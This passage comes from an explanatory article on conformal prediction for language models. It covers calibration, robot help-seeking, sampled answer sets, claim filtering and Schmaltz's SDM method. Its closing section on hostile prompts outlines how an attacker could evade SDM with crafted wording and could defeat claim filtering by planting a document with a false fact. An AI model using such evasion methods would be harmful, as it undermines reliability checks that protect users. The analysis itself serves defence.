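Correctness is also harder to define than it is for a sign, which has one true label. Many differently worded answers can be right, and a long answer can be right except for one date. Someone has to judge whether each calibration answer is good enough, and the guarantee is then for correctness as judged by that person, including any mistakes they make.

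The exchangeability assumption also fits users' prompts poorly. People ask about whatever is in the news, and they rephrase a question when they dislike the first answer, so the next prompt can depend on the model's last answer.

### When the model's own probability is 95%

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. If the prompt asks for "Yes" or "No", the probabilities of these two words can serve as confidence levels. A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which models assigned overly high probabilities even to wrong answers, and in which alignment training made this worse.

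Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, tested two open-weight models, Phi-3.5-mini and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. They had to say whether movie reviews were positive, whether social media posts were positive, and whether short statements were true. The table gives the accuracy of the answers with a probability of at least 95%, followed by the share of all answers that reached this level:

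| Test | Phi-3.5-mini | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,583 movie reviews | 93% / 98% | 93% / 100% |
| 4,750 social media posts | 78% / 96% | 68% / 99% |
| 245 statements | 84% / 97% | 73% / 100% |

Mixtral was therefore wrong on about a third of the posts for which its probability was 95% or more. Almost all of these errors were positive posts classified as negative, and it recognised only 35% of the positive posts. The prompt may have contributed to this. It introduced every text as a movie review and asked whether the review was positive, so "No" was an understandable answer to a cheerful post about something else.

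Calibrating on movie reviews didn't fix the problem. On the posts, temperature scaling raised accuracy to 84% for Phi-3.5-mini and 71% for Mixtral. Accepting only conformal sets with one label, using the APS score at ε = 0.05, raised it to 85% and 77%. Both models are old for 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the error in current models. But a threshold fitted to one kind of text can fail on another for any model.

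### Robots that ask for help

An engineer can get a finite list of labels by turning free text into a multiple-choice question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) does this for robots that use a language model to plan. Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next actions, and conformal prediction uses these probabilities to select a set of actions. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. If it contains an action for each bowl, the robot asks which bowl the person meant.

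The target is to complete the task with a chosen probability, counting the person's help, while asking as few questions as possible. This probability applies to the whole task. If each of five steps instead had its own 5% error rate, up to 25% of tasks could fail.

The right action must also be on the list, unless the robot has a "none of these" option. A robot that always asks can succeed even if its confidence level is useless, so the number of questions matters as much as the success rate. *LBAP* (2024) calls the original method a basic baseline and adds an estimate of whether each action is feasible, to bring the model's confidence closer to its actual chance of success.

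### Sampling until the set contains a good answer

Quach and colleagues keep the free text and build a set from sampled answers:

1. The model generates an answer.
2. The system discards it if its quality score is below a threshold $\lambda_2$, or if its similarity to an answer already in the set is above $\lambda_1$. The quality score is the probability that the model gave to the text, adjusted for length.
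3. Otherwise the answer joins the set. The system stops if a confidence score for the whole set has reached $\lambda_3$, and returns to step 1 if it hasn't. In the experiments, it stopped after 20 samples at the latest.

If every sample independently had a 30% chance of being good, seven samples would contain at least one good answer 92% of the time. But real samples are not independent, because they share the model's mistakes. If the model never learned the answer, all twenty samples can be wrong, and then no choice of thresholds reaches the target.

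Calibration has to choose three thresholds at once. The engineers try many combinations on the calibration prompts and count how often the set contains no good answer. Suppose this happens for 35 of 500 prompts and the target error rate is 10%. If the true rate were above 10%, a count this low would have a probability of only about 1%, so the combination passes. A correction for the number of combinations tried makes the test stricter. Among those that pass, the engineers pick one that gives small sets and wastes few samples. The guarantee is

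$$\Pr\Bigl(\Pr(\text{the set contains a good answer}\mid\text{calibration data})\ge1-\varepsilon\Bigr)\ge1-\delta .$$

The outer probability accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative calibration set, whereas the usual conformal guarantee averages over all possible calibration sets. In exchange, the prompts must be drawn independently from one source.

The 2023 experiments covered trivia questions with LLaMA-13B, news summaries with T5-XL, and chest X-ray reports with a model that combined an image encoder with GPT2-small. Over 100 trials, the average error rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets less than half as large as those from a rule that only counted samples.

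The standard for a "good" output varied a lot between tasks. A trivia answer had to match the reference exactly. An X-ray report had to agree with a radiologist's report on 14 findings, as labeled by another network. A summary only had to share a long enough sequence of words with one written by a person. The guarantee for summaries is therefore more about word overlap than truth, since a summary can meet this standard and still name the wrong winner of an election.

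The set also doesn't show which of its answers is the good one. Quach and colleagues partly address this by calibrating a fourth threshold that selects individual sentences, so that all the selected sentences are correct with a chosen probability. *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025) later applied the sampling method to reasoning tasks.

### Removing the least supported claims

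*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that makes a single answer vaguer until it is probably correct, then returns it. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is a safer answer than one that names the farm. The returned answer corresponds to a prediction set, which the system never has to list, of all the more specific statements that would make the answer true. The answer is therefore correct exactly when this set contains the truth.

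The method splits an answer into claims, scores each claim by how well supported it is, and removes those that score below a threshold. In the best version, GPT-4 generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained each claim. GPT-4 also rated its confidence in each claim, and the method used that rating to break ties.

People check whether each claim in the calibration answers is true. An answer's nonconformity score is the score of its best-supported false claim, because the threshold must be above that score to leave only true claims. An answer without false claims gets the lowest possible score.

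Suppose nine calibration answers have scores of 0, 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.92. At ε = 0.2, the threshold is the eighth smallest, 0.80. A new answer about the Eiffel Tower contains five claims:

| Claim | Support | True? | Kept at ε = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is in Paris | 0.99 | yes | yes |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| It opened in 1889 | 0.85 | yes | yes |
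| It was the world's tallest structure until 1931 | 0.55 | no (1930) | no |
| It is made of wrought iron | 0.40 | yes | no |

The remaining answer is correct but has lost a true claim along with the false one. At ε = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.92 and only the claim about Paris remains. At ε = 0.5, it falls to 0.45 and the wrong date remains in the answer.

As in the usual proof, the new answer's best-supported false claim is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so at ε = 0.2 it falls below the threshold 80% of the time. An empty answer counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that anything useful is left.

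Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three collections and checked the claims themselves, because they had found many errors in earlier checks by paid crowd workers. They counted subjective claims as correct. These are approximate results for the version with repeated answers:

| Task | Entirely correct before | Entirely correct after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | half |
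| Questions typed into Google | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Maths problems | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

On biographies, the method usually removed about half of an answer, rather than keeping some answers whole and deleting others. The percentages can still understate the loss. In one maths example, GPT-4 got one of three powers of $i$ wrong, and therefore the sum. The filtered answer kept correct steps but dropped the sum, which was what the question had asked for.

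Fifty questions are too few to set a reliable threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto also split each collection in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The share of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, roughly as the theory predicts. With 25 calibration answers and a target of 80%, the true rate has a 9% chance of being below 70%.

The differences between the three collections show why the mix of prompts matters. A threshold calibrated on Google questions, where 78% of answers were correct to begin with, would probably let through far too many false claims in biographies. The guarantee also holds only if GPT-4 leaves the content of the remaining claims unchanged when it joins them into a text in the last step.

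### Similarity, distance and magnitude

The most recent of these constructions decides only whether to accept a model's answer to a question with a fixed list of labels. Schmaltz's Similarity-Distance-Magnitude (SDM) activation replaces the softmax function at the end of the model. A small added network turns the language model's last-layer numbers into an embedding of 1,000 numbers and a new logit $z'_i$ for each label. The method then combines three signals:

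- **Similarity** ($q$) is a count of matching training examples. Starting with the nearest, the method counts how many in a row have the same label as the new prediction and were themselves classified correctly.
- **Distance** ($d$) runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of calibration examples that were farther from their nearest training example than the new input is from its own. The method computes this share for each class and uses the smallest.
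- **Magnitude** is the logit, as in softmax.

$$\text{SDM}(z')_i=\frac{(2+q)^{\,d\,z'_i}}{\sum_c(2+q)^{\,d\,z'_c}} .$$

With $2+q=e$ and $d=1$, this is ordinary softmax. Suppose there are two labels with logits of 2 and 0, so softmax always gives the first a probability of 0.88:

| Matches in a row ($q$) | Distance signal ($d$) | SDM probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
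| 100 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.50 |

An input farther from the training data than any calibration example therefore gets an even split, however large its logits are. This fixes a weakness of the neighbour scores described earlier, which measured whether neighbours agreed but not how far away they were.

To decide which answers to accept, Schmaltz computes $q'=\min\bigl(q,(2+q)^{p}\bigr)$, where $p$ is the SDM probability of the predicted label. The value of $q'$ is 100 in the first row above and 27 in the third. The method then searches for the smallest cut-off above which about 95% of the calibration examples in each class have a probability of at least 0.95 for their true label. For Phi-3.5-mini on movie reviews, the cut-off was 52.2. The system would therefore reject the third row, and it would accept the first if its probability of 0.999 also passed the threshold for its class.

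The next table again gives accuracy and the share of answers accepted, at a target of 95%. The first results column is for conformal prediction with the APS score on an added network of the same design.

| Test | Phi-3.5-mini, APS | Phi-3.5-mini, SDM | Mixtral 8x7B, SDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 98% / 90% | 99% / 68% | 99% / 74% |
| Social media posts | 68% / 32% | 100% / under 2% | 95% / 2% |
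| Statements | 79% / 52% | 100% / 12% | none accepted |

On unfamiliar text, SDM avoided the large errors of the conformal method, mostly by rejecting nearly everything. It is therefore good at detecting unfamiliar text but poor at classifying social media posts. On familiar reviews, it rejected about a third of the answers, although the model with the added network was already right at least 95% of the time without rejecting any.

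Some of the figures rest on few examples. With Phi-3.5-mini, SDM accepted 12% of statements, or about 29, all of which the model called true. The model was right each time, but 29 correct answers out of 29 are compatible with a true accuracy of 90%. With Mixtral, the search found no cut-off that met the 95% target, but lowering the target to 94% let SDM accept 19% of statements. The model called about ten of these false and was correct on about eight of the ten, which is below the target.

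A stronger competitor, a Bayesian method that models uncertainty in the last layer, accepted 12% of the posts with Mixtral at 96% accuracy, six times as many as SDM. But only 79% of the posts it called negative were negative, so it failed Schmaltz's requirement of 95% accuracy for each predicted label. All the methods had the same nominal target but accepted very different shares, so it is hard to tell how much of SDM's advantage comes from ranking answers better and how much from accepting fewer.

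SDM's class thresholds come from conformal prediction, but the coverage proof doesn't strictly apply. Schmaltz uses the calibration set to choose the final network, scale the distances and search for the cut-off, so calibration examples are no longer interchangeable with new ones. Schmaltz says the accepted region only approximately meets the conditions for conformal coverage, and notes that no method can stay calibrated under every change in the data.

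The method also needs the model's internal numbers, which many commercial services don't provide. Schmaltz suggests passing their output through an open-weight model, but leaves testing this to later work. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Language Models* (Schmaltz, 2025) fine-tunes the language model itself with SDM and reports fewer rejections than strong supervised baselines. Schmaltz works at Reexpress AI, and *Reexpress* presents a data-analysis platform built on an earlier form of the method. The code is public, so other researchers can check the results.

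### Hostile prompts

Schmaltz first described SDM at length in a February 2025 paper, initially claiming to "solve" the neural-network robustness problem. In later versions, Schmaltz claims to "address" it, which fits the evidence better. The conference version of the shorter paper, *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2026), calls the method "more robust" than softmax. The hardest inputs in that paper were texts with their words in random order, and SDM reliably rejected the difficult ones. But nobody had arranged the words to get past SDM, so the test gives little evidence of how it would perform under an adaptive attack.

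Such an attack might resemble the one Sitawarin and Wagner used to defeat Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which altered images until most of their neighbours had the same wrong label. Against SDM, an attacker would look for wording whose embedding lies close to many correctly classified training examples of the wrong label. The similarity count, the distance signal and the logit would then all favour the wrong answer. Text is harder to adjust gradually than pixels, so the attack might need many attempts. Still, seeing the scores of 20 altered versions was enough to destroy the accuracy of the language models that sorted network traffic.

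The claim-removal method has a different weakness, which is that it treats agreement between repeated answers as support, and a hostile prompt can produce that agreement. If someone adds a document with the false date 1931 to the Eiffel Tower question, all five extra answers may repeat that date. The claim's support would then rise from 0.55 to nearly 1, above the 0.80 threshold, so the method would keep it. Sampling more answers wouldn't help, since they would all draw on the same document.

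Wrong answers from other models can have a similar effect, as in the experiments in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*. In both cases the attacker can leave the user's question unchanged, so a limit on how many of the question's words may change would not cover either attack.
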